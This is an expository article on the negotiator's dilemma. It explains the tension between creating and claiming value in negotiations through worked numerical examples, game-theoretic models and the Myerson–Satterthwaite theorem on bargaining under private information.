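# The negotiator's dilemma: joint problem-solving and distributive bargaining in multilateral talks

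## What negotiators create and what they divide

In a negotiation, two or more parties who want partly different things look for a joint course of action that each prefers to going its own way. Unions and employers negotiate wages, ministries negotiate draft laws, and governments negotiate treaties. Talks among more than two parties are multilateral. Much of the research on negotiation in game theory, industrial relations and political science separates two tasks: finding agreements that leave the parties as a whole better off, and settling who gets how much. Openness helps parties find better agreements but can leave a party with a smaller share, a conflict known as the negotiator's dilemma.

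### An example with two issues

Two parties, A and B, have two issues to settle. They can divide each issue in any proportion, as two countries might divide the catch from two fish stocks. All of issue 1 is worth 60 points to A and 40 to B, while all of issue 2 is worth 40 to A and 60 to B. Half an issue is worth half its points. If the talks fail, each party gets 30 points.

That 30 is the *no-agreement value*, also called the reservation value. It is what a party gets if the talks fail, and so the least it will accept. This value depends on what happens after the talks fail. When states negotiate a first treaty, failure usually leaves each of them free to act alone. In a standing system that requires unanimity, such as the European Community of the 1980s, failure tends to leave the existing common policy in force, as Scharpf pointed out in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988). A government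 that likes the old policy then has a high no-agreement value and little reason to accept a change.

*Joint gains* are what the parties together get from an agreement beyond what they would have without one. In the example, they equal the total points minus 60.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | Total | Joint gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| A takes issue 2, B takes issue 1 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
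| Both issues halved | 50 | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| A takes issue 1, B takes issue 2 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| A takes issue 1 and half of issue 2 | 80 | 30 | 110 | 50 |
| B takes issue 2 and half of issue 1 | 30 | 80 | 110 | 50 |

Halving both issues is the obvious compromise, but it leaves a third of the possible joint gains unused. The parties collect the rest by a *trade across issues*, or logrolling, in which each gives way on what matters less to it and gains on what matters more. The amount of fish stays the same, but each stock goes to the country that values it more, which adds 10 points for each side. Every agreement in the table meets both parties' minimum, even the one in which each takes the issue it cares less about, so two parties can sign a deal that benefits both and still miss most of the possible gains.

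Adding A's points to B's assumes that the two scales match, as they would if the points stood for money. The *Pareto frontier*, the set of agreements from which no party can gain unless another loses, needs no such assumption. On a graph with A's points on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the frontier starts at the upper left, with 0 for A and 100 for B. B loses the least for each point A gains by conceding issue 1 first. Conceding all of it takes 40 points from B and gives A 60, so the line slopes gently down to the point where each has 60. Any further gain for A has to come from issue 2, where B loses 60 points while A gains 40, so the line drops steeply to 100 for A and 0 for B. The two straight segments form a frontier that bulges outward, with a corner at the full trade.

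Neither A nor B will accept less than 30, the value each gets without an agreement, which rules out both ends of the frontier. The remaining stretch runs from 30 for A and 80 for B, through the corner, to 80 for A and 30 for B. Halving both issues falls well inside the frontier, because B could get nearly 67 while A still got 50. Some moves from a point inside the frontier help both parties, but any move along the frontier that helps one party hurts the other.

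All of this is clear to someone who can see both sets of values, but the parties usually cannot. *Private information* is what one party knows about its own values, costs, options or capabilities and the others do not. Suppose A knows its own values and assumes that B's are the same, 60 for issue 1 and 40 for issue 2. Every possible division then appears to total 100, the trade looks like a loss for B, and halving looks as good as any other division.

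Private information can also concern facts. In *Manager as Negotiator* (1986), Lax and Sebenius describe Les Winston, a metallurgist whose former employer is suing him over a production process. Without an agreement, he faces a trial that lawyers on both sides think he has an even chance of winning, and losing would bankrupt his young firm. Unknown to the company, Winston has also found a second process, so much cheaper that it would make the company's planned new plant obsolete. A joint venture would suit both sides better than a trial. But when he mentions the discovery to one of the company's vice-presidents, the vice-president thinks he is bluffing, and Winston is afraid to prove it by showing the work because the company could take it.

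### Distributive bargaining and joint problem-solving

The standard names for the two tasks come from Walton and McKersie's 1965 book on labour relations, *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations*. Walsh reports in *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years* that the book rests on close reading of transcripts from labour talks. During the United Automobile Workers' negotiations with International Harvester, McKersie also interviewed a union official after the union's closed internal meetings, and he held similar interviews on the company's side.

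*Distributive bargaining* is negotiating over how to divide a given gain or cost. *Joint problem-solving*, which Walton and McKersie called integrative bargaining, is searching together for agreements that are better for the parties as a whole. As *Negotiating Transformation* (Cutcher-Gershenfeld, McKersie and Walton, 1989) restates the distinction, distributive tactics centre on building power relative to the other side and convincing the other side of it, while integrative tactics centre on exchanging accurate information and exploring the interests behind each demand. In the two-issue example, A bargains distributively when it tries to persuade B that A would get 55 without a deal, so that an even split at 50 no longer seems enough. A engages in joint problem-solving when it tells B that it cares more about issue 1 than issue 2 and asks whether B does too.

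Many later readers took distributive and integrative bargaining as a choice between two ways of negotiating, one crude and the other enlightened. Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar (2015) object in *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management* that Walton and McKersie described a spectrum and made no such judgement, since either set of tactics may suit the circumstances. Walton and McKersie had observed that few labour negotiations have anything but a mixed agenda, as Fells (1998) notes in *Overcoming the Dilemmas in Walton and McKersie's Mixed Bargaining Strategy*.

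In 1986, Lax and Sebenius made the mixture of joint problem-solving and distributive bargaining part of what negotiation is. They were not the first to notice the mixture, despite their reputation, and Fells finds their account of the difficulties broadly consistent with the older one. They define negotiation as potentially opportunistic interaction in which parties, with some apparent conflict, seek to do better by deciding jointly than they could otherwise. The parties have something to create because they may do better together, and something to divide because they are in conflict. If nobody manoeuvres for advantage, Lax and Sebenius would call the interaction pure problem solving. They also replaced the names of two kinds of bargaining with the names of two kinds of move, creating value and claiming value, and held that the tension between them is inescapable.

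The change of vocabulary matters in practice. Sebenius argued in a 2015 article, which the law blog Indisputably's *Symposium Book Club* summarises, that no issue is distributive by nature, not even the division of money, because negotiators can link it to something else. In the example, if A and B discuss issue 1 alone, one can gain only at the other's expense. If they add issue 2, they can trade one issue for the other and both gain. A single proposal can also create value and claim it at the same time. If A starts from an even split of both issues, then asks for all of issue 1 while keeping its half of issue 2, the proposal raises the total from 100 to 110 but takes 20 points from B.

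### Four types of negotiation

Any agreement creates some total value and divides it among the parties, but negotiators may care more about one than the other. In *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, the political scientists Scharpf and Mohr (1994) sorted negotiations into types by how much disagreement is likely over creating value and how much over distributing it. They then compared these types in a computer simulation.

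| | Dividing matters little | Dividing matters much |
|---|---|---|
| **Creating matters little** | Negative coordination | Bargaining |
| **Creating matters much** | Problem solving | Positive coordination |

Negative coordination involves hardly any negotiation, because one party presents a finished proposal and the others either accept or veto it. German federal ministries work this way when they design a bill so that no other ministry will object to it. The procedure takes little time and gives the parties little reason to hide anything, but it achieves little. If B proposed to take issue 1 and leave issue 2 to A, A would have no grounds for a veto, since 40 is more than 30, and the two would settle for a third of the joint gains.

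In distributive bargaining, here called simply bargaining, the parties take the frontier as given and argue about the division. Wage rounds and house sales are examples. Unlike a simple veto, bargaining lets one side compensate the other. Suppose the points stand for money and B proposes to take both issues, which gives B 100 and A nothing. A would refuse, but if B adds a payment of 40, both end up above their minimum. By varying the payment, they can reach any division of the 100 points, but they cannot raise the total to 120.

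In problem solving, by contrast, the parties look for the best solution and put its division aside, at least for a time. In pure problem solving, A would support a move from 80 for itself and 30 for B to 60 each, because the total rises by 10, and would not mind losing 20. Scharpf and Mohr admit that this sounds idealistic but insist that it happens quite often under the right conditions. Partners in a joint venture, for example, settle the shares by contract before the work begins. Committees agree on technical standards for telecommunications fairly easily while the technology is new, but with great difficulty once rival products are on the market and each producer can see what it stands to lose.

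In positive coordination, the parties have to create value and divide it at the same time. The model was the task force drawn from several German ministries, whose members had to invent policies across departmental lines while defending their own department's territory. In an earlier study, Scharpf and Renate Mayntz judged it both the most desirable and the most difficult form of coordination in government. The difficulty is the negotiator's dilemma. Most important negotiations, including treaty talks, are of this kind.

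How common pure problem solving is remains debatable. Scharpf was more doubtful in 1988, when he thought that pure bargaining was quite frequent and that problem solving without any bargaining was unlikely. He also suggested that decision systems may have only one stable point, at the bargaining end. The 1994 examples do not really refute this. The joint-venture partners had already bargained over their contract, and the standards committees were free of distributive conflict only because nobody yet knew who would gain. In both cases the division had been moved to another time rather than avoided.

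### Zero-sum games and hostile manners

Scharpf denies any logical connection between how parties negotiate and whether their game is zero-sum, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, or positive-sum, where all can gain. People often equate distributive bargaining with zero-sum games and joint problem-solving with positive-sum games. But the outcomes open to the parties determine whether a game is positive-sum, while bargaining and problem-solving are ways of dealing with those outcomes. The buyer and seller of a house both gain from the sale, yet they may talk only about the price. A and B are in a positive-sum game because every agreement in the table beats 30 each, and they remain in one even if they spend the whole meeting haggling over percentages. In distributive bargaining, the gain under discussion at that moment is fixed. Jared Curhan, a negotiation researcher at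 MIT, told Walsh that many people mistakenly believe the whole negotiation works like a seesaw.

Scharpf also makes the converse claim, that parties may settle a zero-sum conflict better by problem solving, for instance by appealing to shared norms or to a judge. This is less convincing as a point about joint problem-solving, because it depends on his wider sense of the term, which covers any decision guided by common values. If joint problem-solving means searching for agreements that are better for the parties as a whole, a strictly zero-sum game has none, and shared norms can only make the division easier to accept.

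People also often confuse the difference between joint problem-solving and distributive bargaining with the difference between friendly and hostile behaviour. Colleagues who share a goal can fight bitterly over what it requires. Scharpf and Mohr note that disputes about cause and effect, or about the public interest, may be as severe as any conflict over shares. Walton and McKersie avoided this confusion from the start by treating the parties' attitudes towards each other as a separate process with its own tactics.

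A dispute at Xerox in the 1980s shows how a confrontation can start the search for joint gains. The company announced that it would subcontract about 150 jobs. The union replied that it could not cooperate in the company's employee involvement programme while jobs disappeared. Cutcher-Gershenfeld and colleagues report that the two sides then gave a team of hourly workers six months to look for savings, and that the team found more than the $3 million needed to keep the work in house. Some of the savings required changes to work rules, which management and the union later settled in collective bargaining.

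Lax and Sebenius observe that negotiators can guard information and manoeuvre for position while appearing fully cooperative. When B asks in a friendly tone which of the two issues matters more to A, B may be looking for a trade or trying to find out where A has the most to lose by walking away, and A has to answer before it knows which.

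## How the dilemma works, step by step

Lax and Sebenius built their account of the negotiator's dilemma on the double use of an honest answer, which can lead to a trade but can also help the other side to claim more. Their reasoning, which Georgetown University's *Creating & Claiming Value* (2017), a study guide to their chapter, outlines in a series of questions, comes down to five steps:

1. The parties need information to find joint gains, and each of them holds only part of it.
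2. A party that reveals its part helps the others to claim a larger share.
3. A party that withholds or distorts its part helps itself to claim a larger share.
4. The parties cannot check whether the others are telling the truth.
5. So each party withholds or distorts, and some joint gains go unused.

In Scharpf and Mohr's examples, a party can understate its interest in an agreement or slant its account of each option's consequences. Such tactics work in distributive bargaining, but they defeat a joint search for solutions, which needs open communication. The parties that put the most effort into the search are also the easiest for the others to exploit.

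### How far the premises hold

Joint gains depend on information that the parties hold separately, but nobody has to state it openly. In Indisputably's book-club discussion, the legal scholar John Lande describes a labour grievance that a lawyer told him about. The employee, the union and the company said little to each other about their interests, yet reached an agreement that seemed to satisfy all three. Lande's sample was small, but the result is plausible. If B keeps refusing offers of more of issue 1 and shows interest in offers of more of issue 2, A can work out B's priorities. Even a party that says nothing therefore reveals some information each time it refuses an offer.

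Parties can also miss joint gains when neither has private information. Chang, Hwang and Krasa (2024), in *Integrative Negotiation*, model two parties who are equally uncertain whether some alternative would improve on their present arrangement. Before they divide any surplus, they decide together how much to spend on finding out. Each party's interest in the search depends on the share of the surplus it expects and on its own search costs. If these differ too much between the parties, they may not search at all.

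Suppose a joint study would cost A and B 5 points each and produce a gain of 20 points on average. If they split the gain equally, each expects to come out 5 points ahead. If A is strong enough to take 80 per cent of the gain, B expects 4 points for a cost of 5 and refuses, so A gets nothing. Chang and colleagues show that a party's payoff can fall in this way as its bargaining power rises. Distributive conflict can therefore spoil joint problem-solving even without the private information that Lax and Sebenius assume.

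A seller can gain by hiding the lowest price it would accept. Less obviously, a party can also gain by hiding a proposal that would benefit both sides. *On the Strategic Disclosure of Feasible Options in Bargaining* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2011) shows this with a model in which two parties get nothing unless they agree on an option. Each has found one workable option, which divides a total payoff of 1 between them, and neither knows what the other has found. Each then decides whether to disclose its option, with proof that it works. If only one party does so, they adopt that option. If both do, they choose between the two by a fixed rule, such as a coin toss.

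Nobody loses by accepting either option, since the alternative is nothing. Yet a party whose option would give it only a small share does better to keep quiet and hope that the other side has found something more favourable. If every division is equally likely and a coin decides, a party keeps quiet when its own option would give it less than about 0.236. At exactly that share, speaking and silence are equally good:

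- The other side stays silent 23.6 per cent of the time. Speaking then earns the party 0.236 instead of nothing, which is worth about 0.056 on average.
- The other side speaks 76.4 per cent of the time, with an option that would give the party 0.382 on average. Adding its own poorer option to the draw costs the party half the difference, or 0.073, which again comes to about 0.056 on average.

Both parties keep quiet, and leave with nothing, in about 5.6 per cent of cases. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which in this model brings the expected shares as close to equality as the two options allow, parties keep quiet only below about 0.183, and the failure rate falls to about 3.3 per cent. But de Clippel and Eliaz prove that some chance of failure remains under any rule that always compromises between two competing options. This result strongly supports the claim that parties gain by withholding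 information, because the information here is verifiable and useful to both sides. It also shows that withholding is a matter of degree, since parties with reasonably good options disclose them.

Parties can often pay to check what the other side tells them. Bac (2001), in *On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations*, gives the example of a foreign mining company that, to get low taxes, tells a host government to expect modest profits, and hides how much environmental damage the mine will do. The government can hire experts to examine the project. In Bac's model, one party proposes a clause that may be sincere or misleading, and the other can reject it, accept it without inspection or pay to inspect it. Accepting without inspection makes sense only if the proposer is sincere often enough. If the government would lose three times as much from a misleading clause as it would gain from a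 sincere one, it needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that the clause is sincere.

Even affordable inspection does not end deception. If the government inspected every clause, the company would stop misleading it. The government could then stop paying for inspections, and the company would again gain by misleading it. When deception is tempting, the company therefore misleads some of the time and the government inspects some of the time. Bac also finds a worse outcome that can sustain itself, in which the government rejects every offer without inspecting it and the company has no reason to make a sincere one.

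### The two-issue example as a game

In a simplified version of the two-issue example, A and B each decide whether to be open or to withhold, without knowing the other's decision. The payoffs are illustrative.

If both are open, they find the full trade and get 60 each. If both withhold, they halve each issue and get 50 each. If only B is open, A learns that B cares more about issue 2 and hides that its own priorities are the opposite. A then asks for all of issue 1 and a quarter of issue 2, which gives A 70 and B 45. B thinks that A shares its priorities, so it believes the split is only 55 to 45 in A's favor.

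A can make this division look fair by pretending it would get 40 points without a deal. B believes there are 100 points to divide, so if A needs 40 and B needs 30, an equal split of the remaining 30 gives A 55 and B 45. If only A is open, B can do the same to A.

| | B is open | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A is open** | A 60, B 60 | A 45, B 70 |
| **A withholds** | A 70, B 45 | A 50, B 50 |

A does better by withholding, whatever B does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if B is open, and 50 instead of 45 if B withholds. The same is true of B, so both withhold and each get 50, although both would prefer 60. Game theorists call this a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess they fare worse than if both had stayed silent.

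Even if A has no wish to exploit B, it may withhold to protect itself, because it loses 5 points by being open when B withholds. The joint total falls more when both parties protect themselves this way than when one deceives the other. The full trade gives them 120 points together. They get 115 if A deceives an open B, and 100 if both withhold.

The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma has limits. The suspects cannot talk to each other or veto the outcome, whereas B can ask questions, reveal a little at a time and refuse A's proposal. The suspects also know each other's payoffs, but B does not know A's. If B could read the table above, A could not deceive B about A's values. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging Conventional Explanations of International Cooperation*, objects to simple matrix games for this reason. Such games can represent a conflict over shares and a loss of joint gains, but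 they usually do so by leaving out the parties' uncertainty and need to learn.

Sebenius also objects to treating cooperation as a matter of yes or no, because parties can cooperate and still miss much of what they could have gained. This can happen even when they have revealed everything to each other, because hard bargaining doesn't require secrets. Suppose two agreements are both better for both parties than a third, but each party has a different favourite. One party can commit itself to the third agreement unless it gets its favourite. If the other refuses to give way, both end up with the worst of the three.

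### When the parties meet again

In a single negotiation, A faces no later consequences for its deception, but B can retaliate if the two expect to negotiate repeatedly. Suppose that each party shares information openly until it finds that the other has withheld some, and withholds its own from then on. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight that a party gives to a point in the next negotiation relative to a point in this one. A δ of 0.9 can reflect the party's patience or its belief that there is a 90 per cent chance of another negotiation.

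If both stay open, A gets 60 every time, which is worth 60/(1 − δ) in total. If A withholds, it gets 70 now and 50 every time after that, which is worth 70 + 50δ/(1 − δ). Staying open is at least as good when

δ ≥ (70 − 60)/(70 − 50) = 0.5.

A gains 10 points once and then loses 10 points in every later negotiation. If A cares at least half as much about the next negotiation as about this one, the later losses together are at least as large as the gain.

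The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that B always discovers the deception. After the talks, B has an agreement worth 45 to it and believes that A got 55. B cannot tell from the text of the agreement that A got 70. If A's priorities had been the same as B's, A could have made the same statements and signed the same agreement.

Suppose instead that B discovers a deception with probability *q*. A then compares a certain gain of 10 with later losses that it suffers only with probability *q*, and the minimum discount factor rises to 1/(1 + *q*). This minimum is about 0.67 if B discovers half of all deceptions and about 0.91 if B discovers one in ten. B could retaliate on suspicion alone, but then it would sometimes punish an honest A, and both would lose 10 points each time.

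Sebenius's 1992 article lists conditional openness among the ways of managing the tension. The model is tit-for-tat, a strategy in which a party first cooperates and then copies the other's last move. A mistake does less harm under tit-for-tat than under permanent retaliation because cooperation can resume, but a party still has to know whether the other was open last time. The political scientist James Fearon has pointed out that a long future can also make parties bargain harder, because they will live with the division they agree on for longer.

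### Which information others can exploit

The game treats openness as a single choice, but a party can reveal some things and keep others back, and the risks differ greatly.

A party's *no-agreement value* is the most dangerous thing to reveal and contributes least to the search. Suppose A learns that B would accept 30, while B knows nothing about A's minimum. A can demand 80 and leave B with 30, half of what B would get from the full trade. Knowing B's minimum helps only to establish whether any agreement is possible, which matters a great deal when the parties are unsure. It does not help A discover that B prefers issue 2.

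In *Negotiation Analysis*, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa marks this difference with separate terms for full, open, truthful exchange and for a partial version in which the parties tell the truth but hide their minimum. He thought parties making a deal often come close to full exchange, unlike parties settling a dispute. But a party with a good alternative gains by showing it, for instance by producing a rival offer in writing, so the others may take a party's silence as a sign that its alternative is poor.

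A trade across issues requires the parties to know each other's priorities, and revealing these usually does less harm. Suppose A knows B's priorities but cannot press B below an even split. A can pretend to share those priorities and ask for all of issue 1 and a sixth of issue 2. B thinks each side gets 50 points, but A gets almost 67. B gets 10 points less than in the full trade, and the same as if they had halved both issues. The danger grows when A can combine this knowledge with a bluff about its own alternatives, as in the game above.

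*The Inherent Tension Between Value Creation and Value Claiming During Bargaining Interactions* (Craver, 2011) describes how negotiators exaggerate their interest in things they think the other side values and play down their interest in things they think it does not. A would thus pretend to care about issue 2, to win a large concession for giving it up, and pretend not to care much about issue 1, to get it in return for a small one. This distortion is hard to expose, because no document can prove what a party cares about.

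The risk of revealing a *deadline* depends on whom it binds. If A needs an agreement by Friday and B can wait, B can stall until Friday and then make a poor offer. If the talks end for both of them on Friday, stalling also puts B's own gains at risk, so A gives away less by announcing the date. A may also lose by hiding a shared deadline. In the simpler version of Bac's model, in which nobody can mislead, the parties work harder at creating value as the end approaches, because they must do the work at once but benefit only when the talks conclude, and the talks may break down before then. If B does not know that the talks will end on Friday, it may still be saving its effort for later.

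*Facts about the world*, such as costs, technologies or the likely effects of a project, are often easier to verify than preferences. But proving them may mean giving away something valuable, as the metallurgist Les Winston feared when he would not show his work. A party that reveals such a fact cannot take it back if the talks fail. Other facts are risky to reveal because they support the other side's claim to a larger share, as when the mining company's real profit forecast would justify a higher tax. Where neither risk arises, both sides may want the fact known. Two countries that divide a fish stock both need to know how large it is, and the one with better data has little reason to hide a coming collapse unless it hopes to catch the remaining fish before the other does.

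### Creating and claiming at the same time

Many practitioners think that a skilled negotiator can find joint gains and still get a good share. The best-known method for doing both is interest-based or principled negotiation, which Roger Fisher and William Ury set out in *Getting to Yes* (1981). The parties explain the interests behind their demands, invent options before judging them, and settle the division by a standard independent of either side's will, such as the market price or what a court would decide. The textbook chapter *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation* describes problem-solving negotiators who insist on genuinely neutral principles and do not want to do better at their counterpart's expense. If A and B both negotiated like this, they could safely state their priorities, find the full trade and divide the gains equally.

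Several neutral standards may be available, and they can give different results. Two countries sharing fish stocks could divide the catch equally, by population or by past catches, and each can see which standard suits it. Even if the parties agree on a standard in advance, they can foresee how it will apply to the options they reveal. De Clippel and Eliaz, with interest-based negotiation in mind, modelled parties who disclose options first and choose among them afterwards, and found that the parties still withhold some good options. They note that popular guides tell negotiators to suggest solutions one at a time and as quickly as possible, which may be meant to leave them less time for such calculations.

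The method also uses distributive tactics. Chang and colleagues point out that later editions of Fisher and Ury's book stress a party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement as a source of pressure, because the party can threaten to leave. A negotiator who follows this advice is open about interests but also tries to claim a good share.

Craver similarly advises negotiators to be open enough for the parties to learn what they have to share, but not so open that they can no longer claim a larger part of it. This advice is sensible for one party but less reliable when both follow it. Suppose A and B have each guessed the other's priorities and use the distortions Craver describes. A says it cares more about issue 2, and B says it cares more about issue 1. If they believe each other, the obvious trade gives issue 2 to A and issue 1 to B, and each gets 40 points, 10 fewer than if both had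 kept quiet and split everything equally. To avoid this trade, one of them has to admit it was bluffing.

Skilled negotiators can do better than clumsy ones at both joint problem-solving and distributive bargaining. They can reveal their priorities without revealing how well they would do without an agreement, and they can propose standards that the other side will find hard to reject. This skill makes openness less risky, but negotiators still have reason to withhold some information.

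### Habit and perception

Another objection is that negotiators often fail to achieve joint gains because they do not see them. Johnson (2021) reports that people commonly, and usually wrongly, think of economic exchange as zero-sum. De Dreu (2014), in *Negotiating Deals*, adds that negotiators face complex and uncertain information and often fill the gaps from their own point of view. Similarly, Scharpf and Mohr describe parties who concentrate on their own favourite solutions and overlook a third that would suit both better. The parties may notice it only once they accept that neither will get everything it wants.

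A story by the management theorist Mary Parker Follett, which Chang and colleagues retell, illustrates the mistake. Two sisters cut an orange in half and later discovered that one had wanted only the juice and the other only the peel. Neither had an obvious reason to hide what she wanted, since each could have had all of it. In cases like this, asking questions is enough to avoid the mistake. But if the sisters had also been arguing over who should do the washing-up, the one who wanted the juice could have pretended to want the peel too, then given it up in return for not having to do the washing-up.

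Misperception and strategic withholding can therefore support each other. In the game above, A's deception works because B assumes that A's priorities match its own. Correcting that assumption would protect B, but it would not remove the incentive to withhold. The parties in de Clippel and Eliaz's model make no mistakes, yet they still hide options that would benefit both.

Lande doubts that creating and claiming value are as closely tied as negotiation theorists assume, and he would rather study the connection case by case. That is reasonable, since the strength of the incentive to withhold information depends on what the parties have to hide and how easily others can use it. But the remedy depends on why the parties are silent. Training both of them to look for trades should help if they have simply overlooked one, but it may make matters worse if they are withholding information for advantage,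 because A has to understand the trade before it can take 70 points from it.

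## Limits that private information sets on any bargaining procedure

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when two self-interested parties with private information bargain over one object, no procedure can secure all the possible gains unless an outsider puts in money. This limit holds even if the procedure is designed so that negotiators no longer lose by sharing information honestly, whether it uses sealed bids, alternating offers or a neutral coordinator.

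Their model is simpler than the two-issue example. A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. The seller's cost, *c*, is what the object is worth to the seller, and therefore the least the seller will accept. The buyer's value, *v*, is the most the buyer will pay. Each party knows its own figure but has only a rough idea of the other's. A trade is worthwhile whenever *v* is higher than *c*. The joint gain is then *v* − *c*, and the price only determines how the parties divide it.

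### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem concerns four conditions that a good procedure would meet:

- *Truthful reporting pays.* Each party does best on average by reporting its true figure, provided that the other does so too.
- *Participation is voluntary.* A party can stay away after learning its own figure, so it must expect at least as much from taking part as from not trading.
- *There is no outside money.* The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.
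- *Every worthwhile trade happens.* The object changes hands whenever *v* is higher than *c*, and never when it is lower.

No procedure meets all four if the range of the seller's possible costs overlaps the range of the buyer's possible values and every figure within each range is possible. The overlap means the parties cannot be sure beforehand that a trade is worthwhile. When they can be sure, a fixed price solves the problem. For example, if the seller's cost is never above 50 and the buyer's value is never below 60, a price of 55 always suits both.

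Although the first condition requires honesty, the analysis also covers ordinary haggling, in which people bluff, because of an argument called the *revelation principle*. Suppose that each party in a bargaining procedure has found its best strategy, given the other's. A coordinator could ask both parties for their true figures in confidence and then play their strategies for them, bluffs included. The outcome would be the same. Neither party would gain by lying to the coordinator, because a lie would only make the coordinator play a strategy that the party could have chosen for itself but did not. Every procedure therefore has an honest equivalent with the same results, so if no honest procedure can meet the other three conditions, no haggling procedure can either.

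The theorem assumes that both parties skillfully pursue their own gain. People who are more candid than their interests require could do better than the limit it sets.

### Why honesty costs more than the trade yields

The proof is easiest to follow when the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a procedure carries out every worthwhile trade, a buyer with a value of 0.6 gets the object 60 per cent of the time, because the seller's cost is below 0.6 that often. A buyer with a value of 0.5 gets it 50 per cent of the time.

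A buyer who values the object at 0.6 can always pretend to value it at 0.5. This buyer would then get the object half the time, on the same terms as a buyer who really values it at 0.5, but would gain 0.1 more each time. For honesty to be at least as good as pretending, the procedure must leave the buyer at 0.6 at least 0.05 better off than the buyer at 0.5. Adding up such differences in very small steps from 0 shows that a buyer with value *v* must expect a gain of at least *v*²/2. The average of this minimum gain over all possible buyers is 1/6.

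The same reasoning applies to the seller, who can overstate its cost. A seller with cost *c* must expect at least (1 − *c*)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together the parties need 1/3 on average, but the average joint gain, counting zero when no trade is worthwhile, is only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

One scheme that costs exactly this much charges the buyer the seller's reported cost and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither party can change its own price by lying, so neither has a reason to lie. If *v* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.9. Each gains 0.6, the full joint gain, and the outsider pays the 0.6 difference between the two prices.

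For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite give the minimum subsidy as the integral

∫ *F*(*t*) (1 − *G*(*t*)) d*t*

over the range where costs and values overlap. *F*(*t*) is the chance that the seller's cost is below *t*, and *G*(*t*) is the chance that the buyer's value is below *t*. Both factors are positive throughout the overlap, so the subsidy can never be zero.

They also show that without a subsidy, the parties must forgo some worthwhile trades. In the uniform case, the gap between *v* and *c* averages only 1/3 among all worthwhile trades, but it must average at least 1/2 among the trades that go through. The parties raise the average with the least loss by forgoing the trades with the smallest gains.

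### Splitting the difference

A simple auction deals with private information as well as any bargaining procedure can. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983), a buyer and a seller each submit a sealed price. They trade at the average of the two prices if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, and otherwise they don't trade.

If both parties bid honestly, every worthwhile trade would happen, but neither wants to. In the uniform case, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.9 bids about 0.683. Bidding 0.01 more would add a 1.5 per cent chance of trading, with a gain of about 0.217 if the trade happened. But the buyer would also pay 0.005 more in the trades it would make anyway, which have a 65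 per cent chance of happening. The expected benefit and cost are both about 0.00325, so the buyer has no reason to change its bid.

The two prices meet only if *v* is at least 1/4 higher than *c*. This happens with probability 9/32, whereas a trade is worthwhile with probability 1/2. The average joint gain is 9/64, about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. The parties miss almost half of the worthwhile trades but only about a sixth of the gain, because each missed trade is worth less than 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure with voluntary participation and no outside money can produce a higher average joint gain in this case.

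The buyer with a value of 0.9 fails to trade with a seller whose cost is 0.7, because the seller asks about 0.717, which is more than the buyer bids. If the prices become public, the buyer can work out that the seller's cost is 0.7, and both can see that they missed a gain of 0.2. They will then want to reopen the talks. But if they expect this from the start, both will make less generous offers in the first round, since they lose less if it fails. The limit of 27/32 also applies to procedures with several rounds.

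A fixed price is cruder, but gives nobody a reason to lie. If the price is 1/2, the parties trade when the buyer's value is above it and the seller's cost is below it, which realises three quarters of the possible gain. For other distributions, McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that at most half the possible gain is lost if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. A profit-maximising broker who controls the only channel of trade leaves the parties worse off than a fixed price does, because the broker allows only trades in which value exceeds cost by at least 1/2.

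| Procedure, uniform case | Trade happens when | Chance of trade | Average joint gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency, with a subsidy | *v* is above *c* | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Splitting the difference | *v* is at least *c* + 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *v* is above 1/2 and *c* below it | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Profit-seeking broker | *v* is at least *c* + 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12, including the broker's profit | 50% |

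These figures describe the best equilibrium of the auction, and the parties may end up in a worse one. If the seller always asks 1 and the buyer always bids 0, they never trade, and neither can gain by changing only its own price.

### When cheap talk helps

Negotiators usually talk before they make offers. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Such talk seems worthless in bargaining, because every buyer would say "I am not very interested" if that brought a lower price.

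Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, found an exception by adding a round of talk before the split-the-difference auction. Each party says whether it is keen to trade. If both say they are not, the talks end. If only one says it is keen, they go on to bid, but that party can expect a worse price.

A buyer who claims not to be keen gets better terms from a keen seller and no deal from a reluctant one. A buyer with a value of 0.95 has too much to lose from a breakdown, so it admits that it is keen. A buyer with a value of 0.5 would gain little from most deals, so it risks a breakdown by claiming not to be keen. These statements are informative because parties with more at stake care more about getting a deal, relative to the price. If saying "not keen" never ended a negotiation, everyone would say it and nobody would learn anything from it.

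The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit applies no matter what the parties say to each other. In the uniform case, the auction's best equilibrium without talk achieves 27/32 of the possible gains from trade, and talking cannot improve on that. It can help parties who would otherwise do worse, as ordinary hagglers probably would.

*On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, by Backus, Blake and Tadelis, uses millions of online bargaining interactions to study sellers who list items at multiples of $100. These items receive offers 8 to 12 per cent lower but are 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. A round number seems to signal that a seller is keen to sell, because impatient sellers accept the lower price for the better chance of a sale.

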